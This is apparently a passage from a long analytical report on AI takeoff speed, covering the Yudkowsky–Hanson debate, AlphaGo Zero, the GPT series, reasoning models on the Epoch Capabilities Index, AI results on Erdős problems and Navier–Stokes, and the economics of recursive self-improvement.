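Much of the disagreement is about whether the history of other technologies is relevant. In the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, the AI researcher Rohin Shah started from about a 5 per cent chance of something drastic, based on how rarely new technologies have immediate large effects. He would raise that estimate if he learned that general intelligence worked very differently from present neural networks, as nuclear bombs did from gunpowder. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied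 that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans. He compared Shah's reasoning to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. His reply would settle the matter if we knew that AI will resemble humans in the relevant way, but the two sides disagree about that.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) considers the older scenario, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, using very little compute. He doubts that language models will get that far, because he thinks nearly all their power comes from imitating human text. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning method, closer to the one he believes the human cortex uses. The cortex is fairly uniform, the genome that encodes it is small, and people have learned farming, science and rocketry without any change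 to its design. So he thinks the method must be fairly simple, and that a single gaming GPU might be enough to train and run a system that uses it.

Critics argue that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes concedes that valuable ideas rarely go unnoticed for years, but he lists a few that did, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Critics also point out that several alternatives to the Transformer now match it without doing much better, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. The similar performance could also mean that all these designs share a limitation that a brain-like method would not have.

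### AlphaGo Zero

People have studied the board game Go for centuries. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, after learning partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. *More AI self training victories* (2017) reports that it played nearly five million games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move, and then beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialized chips in that match, while the earlier version used 48.

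Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded all human knowledge of the game and ended up with a stronger program. The design had also become simpler, with one neural network instead of two, and a single laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted this and would have lost money betting against such fast progress. He thought the truth was more extreme than his own position.

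In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, Hanson recounts answering that seeing one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often earthquakes of each size occur. Two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that advances as large as AlphaGo Zero come on average once every ten years on Hanson's view and once every two years on Yudkowsky's. Seeing exactly one in five years would slightly favour Hanson, since the chance of that is about 30 per cent on his view and 21 per cent on Yudkowsky's. Seeing exactly two would favour Yudkowsky by more than three to one, since the chance is about 8 per cent on Hanson's view and 26 per cent on Yudkowsky's.

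This calculation covers only how often large advances occur, but Yudkowsky was also impressed by how AlphaGo Zero achieved this one, without human knowledge and with a simpler program. Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He doubted that a few such tools would ever do most of the work in an economy. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he called AlphaGo a lump, but no lumpier than the previous 70 years of computing.

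Go is also unusually well suited to a program that learns alone, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won. Yudkowsky acknowledged this but noted that people still took centuries to learn to play it well. According to the review of the debate, DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, needed human games to get started.

DeepMind's lead was short, which bears on the question of locality. In May 2018, seven months after the announcement, Facebook released a strong program based on the published method. Forecasters had some warning of the earlier victory over Lee. After DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten a weaker professional, users of two forecasting sites gave it about a 65 per cent chance of beating Lee.

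AlphaGo Zero also didn't depend on a new fundamental idea. A backgammon program had learned by playing itself in the early 1990s. DeepMind achieved a large, fast gain by combining that approach with deep networks and a known method of searching through possible moves, and running the system on powerful chips.

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that could also learn chess, may have been a jump in the number of games one system could learn to play well. AI Impacts asked whether anyone had been trying to improve that measure before. The same question applies to EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky said that this result, if true, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view of modern AI. But Christiano's prediction is about abilities that people are working hard to improve, so the result falsifies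 it only if there was already a serious effort to build programs that learn from so little play.

### The GPT series

OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, but nearly the same design. People have cited these models as evidence for at least three of the four views.

Yudkowsky emphasized how much one simple network could do. He said that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many fields, and that GPT-3 had turned out simpler and more general than even Yudkowsky himself had argued. The review of the debate found no clear version of this prediction in the text. Yudkowsky has also called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow", so he doesn't regard the model as the kind of general intelligence he predicted.

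Hanson thinks it important that the models needed huge amounts of hardware and a large share of what people have written. In 2011 he claimed that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously", which is a good description of how OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3. According to the review, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundred little things.

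That last point supports Hanson less than it seems to. One reader of the review replied that the main difference was far more compute, and that many of the little things were engineering work that made it possible to train on more chips. If so, the gain came mostly from resources rather than from ideas, whether a few large ones or many small ones. The first system to reach a new level may also contain complications that later developers can remove.

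The GPT series fits Christiano's prediction well, because each model was a weaker version of the next. GPT-2 could write a few plausible paragraphs, GPT-3 could do simple tasks from a handful of examples, and GPT-4 was useful enough for many people to pay for. Byrnes can accept this, since he expects the sudden gain to come from a different method.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by events since their debate. It worded each prediction so that Yudkowsky was on the affirmative side.

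| Prediction on Yudkowsky's side | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world by hand, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before computer emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AI systems won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson |
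| Human knowledge matters little if the design is right | Unclear |
| Simple designs will work across many fields | Unclear, since Yudkowsky probably didn't predict it |

The review concluded that Hanson had done a little better. It also judged that the world looked more like his view on the number of insights, but it counted this among the questions whose answers depend on how one reads the debate.

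Several readers disputed the review's verdict on exchanging knowledge. The review had noted that developers can average the numbers inside two related image generators and get a sensible result. One reader said this doesn't work for language models, which can learn from each other's outputs but can't directly share what is inside them. Christiano agreed and added that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, which we would not expect on Hanson's view. The verdict for Hanson on improvements in method seems much more secure, because nearly everyone adopted the Transformer after Google published it.

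Christiano thought two other results were clearer than anything in the table. Very general AI designs arrived sooner than most people expected, which favoured Yudkowsky, while the need for enormous investment favoured Hanson. The point about timing is serious because, as late as 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Few people who follow the field would now be so confident.

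A third objection is that better algorithms can reduce the need for compute. If developers can match an old model with one a tenth of its size, using a tenth of the training compute, that partly supports Yudkowsky's side. But his prediction about desktop computers still fails, since even the more efficient models need far more compute than anything he described.

The result also depends on which predictions are included and how they are weighted. The reviewer read about 700 pages and included only predictions that events had already tested, which excludes FOOM itself. A reader who gives the Cyc question a lot of weight could judge the two men's records equal.

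The review also treats the number of insights and their spread as parts of the same dispute, but the evidence on language models shows that they are separate questions. A large idea doesn't give one team a large lead if everyone learns about it at the same time. One change of architecture probably did more for efficiency than any other, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But its inventors published it, competitors copied it, and many companies had to invest for years to get the full benefit, as Hanson would have predicted.

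### Reasoning models and the Epoch index

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. The model learned to write out its reasoning, and it did much better than earlier models on mathematics and programming.

One way to measure the jump is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to 130.0 in June 2024, or about 3.4 points a year. Three months later, o1-preview scored 135.9, a gain of 5.9 points that would have taken about 1.75 years at the earlier rate. This put o1-preview about a year and a half ahead of the earlier trend.

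This is well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. Its chart of computer chess ratings shows a bigger jump in 2007, of a little over five years.

The estimated acceleration depends on where the earlier trend starts. GPT-4 was a big advance, and the best score rose slowly for a while afterward, so a trend line that starts with GPT-4 is unusually flat. Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90 per cent faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year, which is steeper than the line from GPT-4 because Epoch's trend also includes older models.

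| Trend used for comparison | Points a year | Size of the o1-preview jump |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to June 2024 | 3.4 | 1.5 years |
| Epoch's trend before April 2024 | about 8 | about 6 months |
| Epoch's trend since September 2024 | 14 | about 2 months |

The last row uses hindsight, so nobody could have calculated it at the time. It shows that a jump can almost disappear if it marks the start of a faster trend. The size of the jump also depends on the end point. The full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, scored 142.3. If we treat everything from June to December as one jump, it equals a little over three years of progress on the flattest trend. The o1-preview jump would have equaled ten years of progress only if the earlier trend had been less than 0.6 points a year.

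None of these figures suggests a leap of the kind Yudkowsky described. But growth was faster afterward, and AI Impacts found that technologies often improve faster after a major advance, so reasoning models may be such an advance. The faster growth could also have other causes, such as higher spending.

OpenAI's o1 mostly combined existing ideas. Researchers already knew that language models do better when they write out their working, and reinforcement learning is decades old. Other companies caught up quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several tests, and published its training method. This is closer to Hanson's picture than to one project racing ahead. On the other hand, a model can learn to reason about problems with checkable answers without copying a human solution to each one. Yudkowsky's claim that human knowledge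 is dispensable therefore looks somewhat better than it did when the review scored it, although the models still begin by learning from human text.

### Steady index, sudden benchmarks

The index has risen fairly steadily since o1-preview. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page from that month. The best score grew by about 15 points a year up to GPT-5 and about 16 a year after it. These averages make the growth look smoother than it was, because nearly half of the gain up to GPT-5 came within three months, between o1-preview and the full o1.

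Progress on some individual benchmarks has been much more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which an AI system has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best score among leading AI models was 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

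On the same day, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra using a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness included features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, which is the information it can draw on at any one time. The 62.7 per cent score comes from the standard harness, so it is the one to compare with the scores of other companies' models. Switching harnesses partway through the series would exaggerate how quickly the models had improved.

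The rise to 62.7 per cent is still very fast, but thresholds can explain much of it. When a task requires many correct steps in a row, the score can stay near zero and then rise sharply while accuracy on each step improves gradually. If a game takes 20 such steps, a system that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time will finish only about 1 per cent of games. At 95 per cent per step it will finish 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent.

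A common way to allow for this is to use the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction. This turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The three scores become −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. They rose by about 4.5 in the four months to July and 1.4 in the following six weeks, which is roughly one unit a month in both periods, although progress seems to have sped up greatly when measured in percentage points. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and developers may have worked harder on this kind of task once the benchmark existed.

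AI Impacts' method can't measure the size of this jump, because the benchmark was new and had no earlier trend. AI Impacts treats a measure's first rise from zero separately, since every new measure has one. It argues that an important rise of this kind should also appear in some broader measure people were already tracking. The Epoch index is such a measure for ARC-AGI-3, and it stayed close to its trend. But it combines so many benchmarks that a sudden, large improvement in one kind of task would change it little.

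Yudkowsky's view doesn't require the index to jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. A smooth index is evidence against sudden changes in general ability, but not against sudden changes in what people can do with that ability. Forecasters would need to know where the important thresholds are to predict changes of the second kind, and people usually find out only after a system has crossed them.

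### Why steady progress doesn't mean steady ideas

Spending on AI grew throughout this period. The review of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate says that the compute used to train AI systems doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it kept growing at about that rate, or fourfold a year. Capability could therefore have risen steadily because spending did, even if new ideas arrived irregularly.

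Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of a developer's methods. Suppose a developer's index score rises by ten points whenever its effective compute increases tenfold. In one year it buys ten times as much compute and finds no better methods. In the next it buys 2.5 times as much, and a new method makes training four times as efficient. The score rises by ten points in both years, although all the new ideas came in the second.

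Companies may deliberately smooth progress by buying more hardware when research is slow. They also decide when to release a model, so a graph of public releases can hide a sudden gain inside a laboratory or make several smaller gains look like one.

This is a problem for Hanson as well as for Yudkowsky. A steady index fits many small innovations, but it also fits a few large ones whose benefits arrive gradually as developers scale them up, as the Transformer's did. Byrnes's prediction is even harder to test, because he expects ordinary progress in language models until somebody discovers a different method. Another year of smooth progress is therefore hardly any evidence against him, though it also gives no support to his claim that such a method exists.

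To find out how evenly the ideas arrived, researchers would have to extend experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues to reasoning models.

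## Tests of AI systems as discoverers

AI systems have recently started to solve open problems in mathematics and to do part of the research that produces better AI. Researchers can therefore test two claims directly. The first is that AI systems can find new results only within existing concepts. The second is that this limit would hardly matter, because automated incremental research could bring fast gains in intelligence without any new concept.

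### Answering questions and asking them

Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, explained why he doubted this. He argues that language models are good at answering questions people already know how to ask, whereas great scientists ask new ones. An Einstein in a data centre would have to "ask questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Similarly, he says that mastering the rules of Go is impressive but inventing such a game would be harder.

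Wolf calls current models "yes-men on servers" because they rarely challenge what people tell them. According to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says*, he would instead want models to question their own training data, try approaches that seem wrong at first, get new ideas from very little input and ask unexpected questions that lead to new research.

The distinction is useful, but asking a new question is different from producing a new concept. Turing's universal machine and the structure of DNA came from work on questions that people had already asked. A system that only answered other people's questions might therefore still cause a conceptual revolution. Wolf's argument is stronger for discoveries like penicillin, where somebody had to notice that an accident was interesting.

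### Whether old concepts rule out new ones

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about machine learning in general. Heather Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, describes two arguments that machine learning can't give science "strong novelty". In both arguments, the term means a change in the concepts scientists use.

Emanuele Ratti, writing about molecular biology in 2020, ranked new results in three levels. Suppose biologists train a program to find genes involved in a disease. At the lowest level, it finds one more gene that works in a way they already understand. At the middle level, it finds a pattern that forces them to change their account of how such genes work. At the highest level, its results change what they mean by a gene. Ratti thought machine learning could in practice reach only the lowest level. Biologists use their existing concepts to label the training examples,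 or to interpret the groups that a program finds without labels, so he concluded that the concepts can't change. He thought the middle level was possible in principle, but not in practice, because biologists judge a surprising output by the theory they already have.

Florian Boge was more cautious in 2022. He accepted that deep learning might prompt a radical change of concepts, but he argued that a network's internal numbers don't come with an interpretation. Where there is little theory to guide interpretation, someone still has to supply the "exotic" idea that explains what the network has found.

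Champion replies that old labels don't determine everything a program can teach us. Seismologists already know what an aftershock is, so they can train a network to predict where aftershocks will happen. They want to learn how the main earthquake is related to its aftershocks, which the labels don't specify. Particle physicists can use even less theory by labelling events only as "background" or "anomaly" and then searching the anomalies for new kinds of particle.

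Her reply to Ratti seems right. Physicists discovered X-rays with equipment designed using the old concepts. If old concepts in the design of an instrument ruled out new ones in the results, no instrument could ever have led to a conceptual change. Boge's point is harder to answer, since a strange output is not yet a new idea. But he was writing about networks that only make predictions, and a language model can also propose explanations. Champion counts surprise and other effects on the direction of research as strong novelty, which makes strong novelty much easier to find, but a surprising result is not necessarily a conceptual revolution.

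*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes another argument, specifically about language models, using the example of Max Planck. Around 1900, classical physics implied that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at high frequencies, which was absurd. Planck avoided this by assuming that energy is exchanged only in fixed amounts, *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a constant. Nothing in classical mechanics suggested this assumption. The paper argues that scientists can absorb a small discrepancy by adjusting a theory, but that a contradiction of this size requires new basic rules, which reasoning from the old rules cannot provide. It cites a similar argument by Zahavy, who uses the example of Einstein's general relativity and thinks language models lack the bodily experience that gives physical words their meaning.

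These are reasons to expect a limit rather than measurements of one. A model's training data describes many scientists who gave up a basic assumption, and the model might learn to do the same in a new case. Zahavy's version also has little bearing on pure mathematics, where bodily experience probably matters less.

### Discoveries the model hasn't read about

Asking a model to make a famous discovery is a flawed test, because today's models have read the history of science. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers gave a language model with 20 billion parameters two competing explanations of some evidence and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence in new terms. In one case, the two explanations for why distant exploding stars look faint were dark energy and grey dust. The researchers used three historical cases and two invented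 ones, each in three versions, and asked the model about each version twelve times.

The model did far better than chance overall when given the real names, but no better than chance when every name was replaced with a meaningless one. Its accuracy on dark energy fell from 67 per cent to 42, where chance is 50. Relativity was the exception, at 100 per cent even without the real names, because the model could recognize the formula (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) whatever the letters stood for. The test covered only five cases and one fairly small model, so it can't show what better models would do, but it does show that a model may seem to understand a conceptual change when it only remembers it.

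A better test would use a model trained only on text written up to a certain date, and several such models now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models with training cutoffs between 1875 and 1930, including one called GPT-1900. In principle, a researcher could give GPT-1900 the experimental results that puzzled physicists in 1900 and see whether it comes up with relativity.

No test like this seems to have produced a trustworthy result yet, and getting one would be difficult because the models are weak. A common measure of a model's ability is bits per byte, the number of bits a computer needs to store each byte of text (roughly one character) using the model's predictions. Lower is better. TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913, needs about 1.24 on text from before its cutoff, while a modern model of similar size needs about 0.86 on text from before its own. If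 TypewriterLM failed to discover relativity, nobody could tell whether it lacked originality or general ability.

A success would be ambiguous too, because the model might have got the answer from a later editor's preface or a wrongly dated book in its training data, or from the question itself. A researcher who asks a model trained on text up to 1900 whether time could pass at different rates for different observers has already supplied much of the idea, just as MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker supplies the idea of the wheel by describing it.

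### Sixty-eight open problems

Problems that nobody has solved avoid this difficulty, because no model can have read the solution. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026, when 652 were still open, Bloom chose the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult for a benchmark. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a person, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

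A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each of five leading models got one unaided attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. These attempts don't count towards its score, but they brought the total to five.

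| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. Another 172 attempts on most of the other problems produced no solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concluded that such breakthroughs were real but still fairly uncommon.

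According to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. A score of 2 out of 68 is therefore a better measure of one system on a small budget than of what AI could do that autumn.

The score may also be too low as a measure of mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of those lines were for a known theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean.

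### Whether the solutions contain new ideas

GPT-6 Astra's result on Problem 1, for example, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Two examples are {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For both of these sets 2ⁿ is 16, so the fractions are 8/16, or 0.5, and 7/16, or about 0.44. The best earlier construction for large sets reached 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small.

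The proof uses linear algebra to build a series of matrices, or grids of numbers, and turns them into the sets. Bloom later restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular patterns of points, because he found that more natural. The answer was new and went against Erdős's expectation, but the tools are familiar. Before the test, Bloom expected that a solution to any problem on his list would very probably contain important new ideas. He and Adamczewski warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method. They add that experts may need a long time to tell such a solution from one with important new ideas, and they hadn't yet reached a verdict on these five.

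The six disproofs of problem 74 used three different arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also used three. Like multiple discoveries by people, this suggests that the solutions were within reach, and that mathematicians may have missed them because they lacked time or attention rather than a concept. But the same model produced all ten solutions, so they are less independent than solutions from ten people would be.

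Adamczewski and Bloom partly agree with Wolf. Their benchmark measures how well a system solves problems but not how well it finds them, and finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering what an important intermediate result should state is often much harder than proving it.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

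The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof by an internal AI system that a flow can break down. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the system took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to put it into Lean. The institute calls the problem "apparently" solved, and its own review will take much longer.

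The 166-page proof described in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) may be the clearest example so far of a great result that brought little new understanding, at least at first. NPR reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but find it very hard to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

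Mathematicians had also expected this result. Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next of the institute's seven famous problems to be solved. Two mathematicians who were close to a solution, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Until the dispute is resolved, it is hard to say how much of the idea came from the model.

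On 6 October OpenAI followed with a much larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) says the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that each result took, on average, as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model solved roughly 9 per cent of the problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof had needed a large number of agents.

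Much of this work still needs checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a wrong sign, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious. Mathematicians had not confirmed one manuscript's purported proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in the theory of computing, when International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

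A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but not that the statement is important, that it captures the original question or that the proof contains a new idea. Mathematicians disagree about whether the recent proofs contain new ideas. Michael Douglas of Harvard told Scientific American that the release began "a new era", while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* mentions results that other people had already obtained. Similarly, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results OpenAI published in August used other people's recent ideas without properly citing them.

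These complaints are partly about manners and credit, and they don't show that the ideas are old. A better sign of a new concept would be other people or AI systems using it to solve problems it wasn't meant for, which takes time. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its disproof from May has already led to further work in both fields, but the company has an interest in saying so. Bloom, who doesn't work for OpenAI, calls that disproof and two other AI solutions a watershed because the problems were famous and many people had tried to solve them.

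The October release also provides some evidence against Wolf's limit. Several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this and hasn't published the prompts. If the mathematicians are right, the model can already pose questions that specialists find surprising, though posing a new question within an established field is a much smaller step than developing relativity.

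### Doing research and predicting it

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Most research has no such check, and AI's results there are weaker. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are very few, and people who have spent months on a question may not judge someone else's answer neutrally. Still, the result is consistent with that of the agent that improved a picture classifier by testing ideas from published papers. The agents in both examples could run experiments, but there is little evidence that they could come up with good ideas of their own.

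Good researchers also have some sense of which ideas will work. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested AI models for this sense using 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight fields. For each event, the researchers wrote several kinds of question. One asks whether a given advance will happen, one is multiple choice, and one asks the model to propose a way of achieving the advance.

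A model might have read about an event, so the researchers compared its scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training texts end. If a model does much better on earlier events, it is probably remembering them. The researchers found that the models were poor at judging whether an advance would happen, when, and how large it would be. People, including the designers of big telescopes, are often poor at this too, so the scores don't show that AI systems are worse than human experts.

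Models do better when the choice is narrower. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas and asked models which idea in each pair had scored higher on a particular benchmark. After training on this task, models with 8 billion parameters did better than the leading general models. Both ideas in each pair already exist, so the test doesn't measure the ability to invent new ones. But choosing well between known ideas would save an automated laboratory a lot of compute, which could speed up incremental research even if the laboratory never produced an original idea.

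### When better AI speeds up AI research

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion might not follow, because even fully automated research can slow down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

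By one measure, the efficiency of training methods rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months. Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 50 points in a year, so it grows by 50 per cent. When it reaches 200, they have to add more than 100 points a year for the growth rate to rise. If they add 80, they have made a larger gain than before, but the growth rate falls to 40 per cent.

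Better methods can affect later research in two ways. They may make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they also make AI systems more capable, which lets those systems do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link with an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress in efficiency keeps speeding up, with no extra people or compute, if

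*s* + *c* × *r* > 1

Here *s* is the direct effect of present efficiency on the yearly amount of improvement, *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and *r* is the effect of capability on the yearly amount of improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that *s* and *c* are both 0.5 and *r* is 0.6. The total, *s* + *cr*, is then 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If AI systems become useful enough in research to raise *r* to 1.2, the total is 1.1, and growth speeds up. Studies of other industries, from farming to computer chips, have found values of *s* well below 1, so whether growth speeds up depends on how much the AI systems add.

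Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. On this estimate, the loop is real but not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

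Both figures are rough. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a gain of 9 per cent per point would multiply research productivity by about 3.6 every year, and 15 per cent would multiply it by about 8. Even the lower figure is a very large claim to base on engineers' reports. It could easily be too high if they write code faster but then wait for experiments to finish. But Cunningham and colleagues say the figure has been increasing, and they don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

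The developers' self-reported measurements also show gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September the company added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, as rated by its own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. If coding took up only a fifth of people's time, for example, having AI write 80 per cent of the code would save little time.

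Several shortages could weaken the loop. AI systems might do most of a research project but still need people to choose its direction. Experiments also need compute, and a laboratory with ten times as many ideas but no more chips cannot test most of them right away. A compute shortage would matter most for improvements whose value appears only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems could become much better at making training more efficient without becoming much better at the other work people want from them.

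Incremental research can produce an accelerating gain without a conceptual revolution, if enough small improvements remain and AI systems can find them fast enough. If the small improvements within present methods begin to run out, *s* will fall, and the acceleration may stop until a person or an AI system has a better idea. The equation has no separate term for new concepts, and past values of *s* come from periods when people occasionally produced them, including the Transformer. Those values may therefore be too high for a laboratory whose AI systems can only refine what they already know.

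## Expert judgement and the room forecasts leave for unforeseen insights

Forecasters who use the equation for self-improving AI research still have to judge whether progress depends on a concept no one has discovered yet. They can ask the researchers who build AI systems. They can also treat the number of missing ideas as unknown and work out how that uncertainty affects the predicted dates.

### What researchers say about present methods

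AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, includes a survey of 475 people. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

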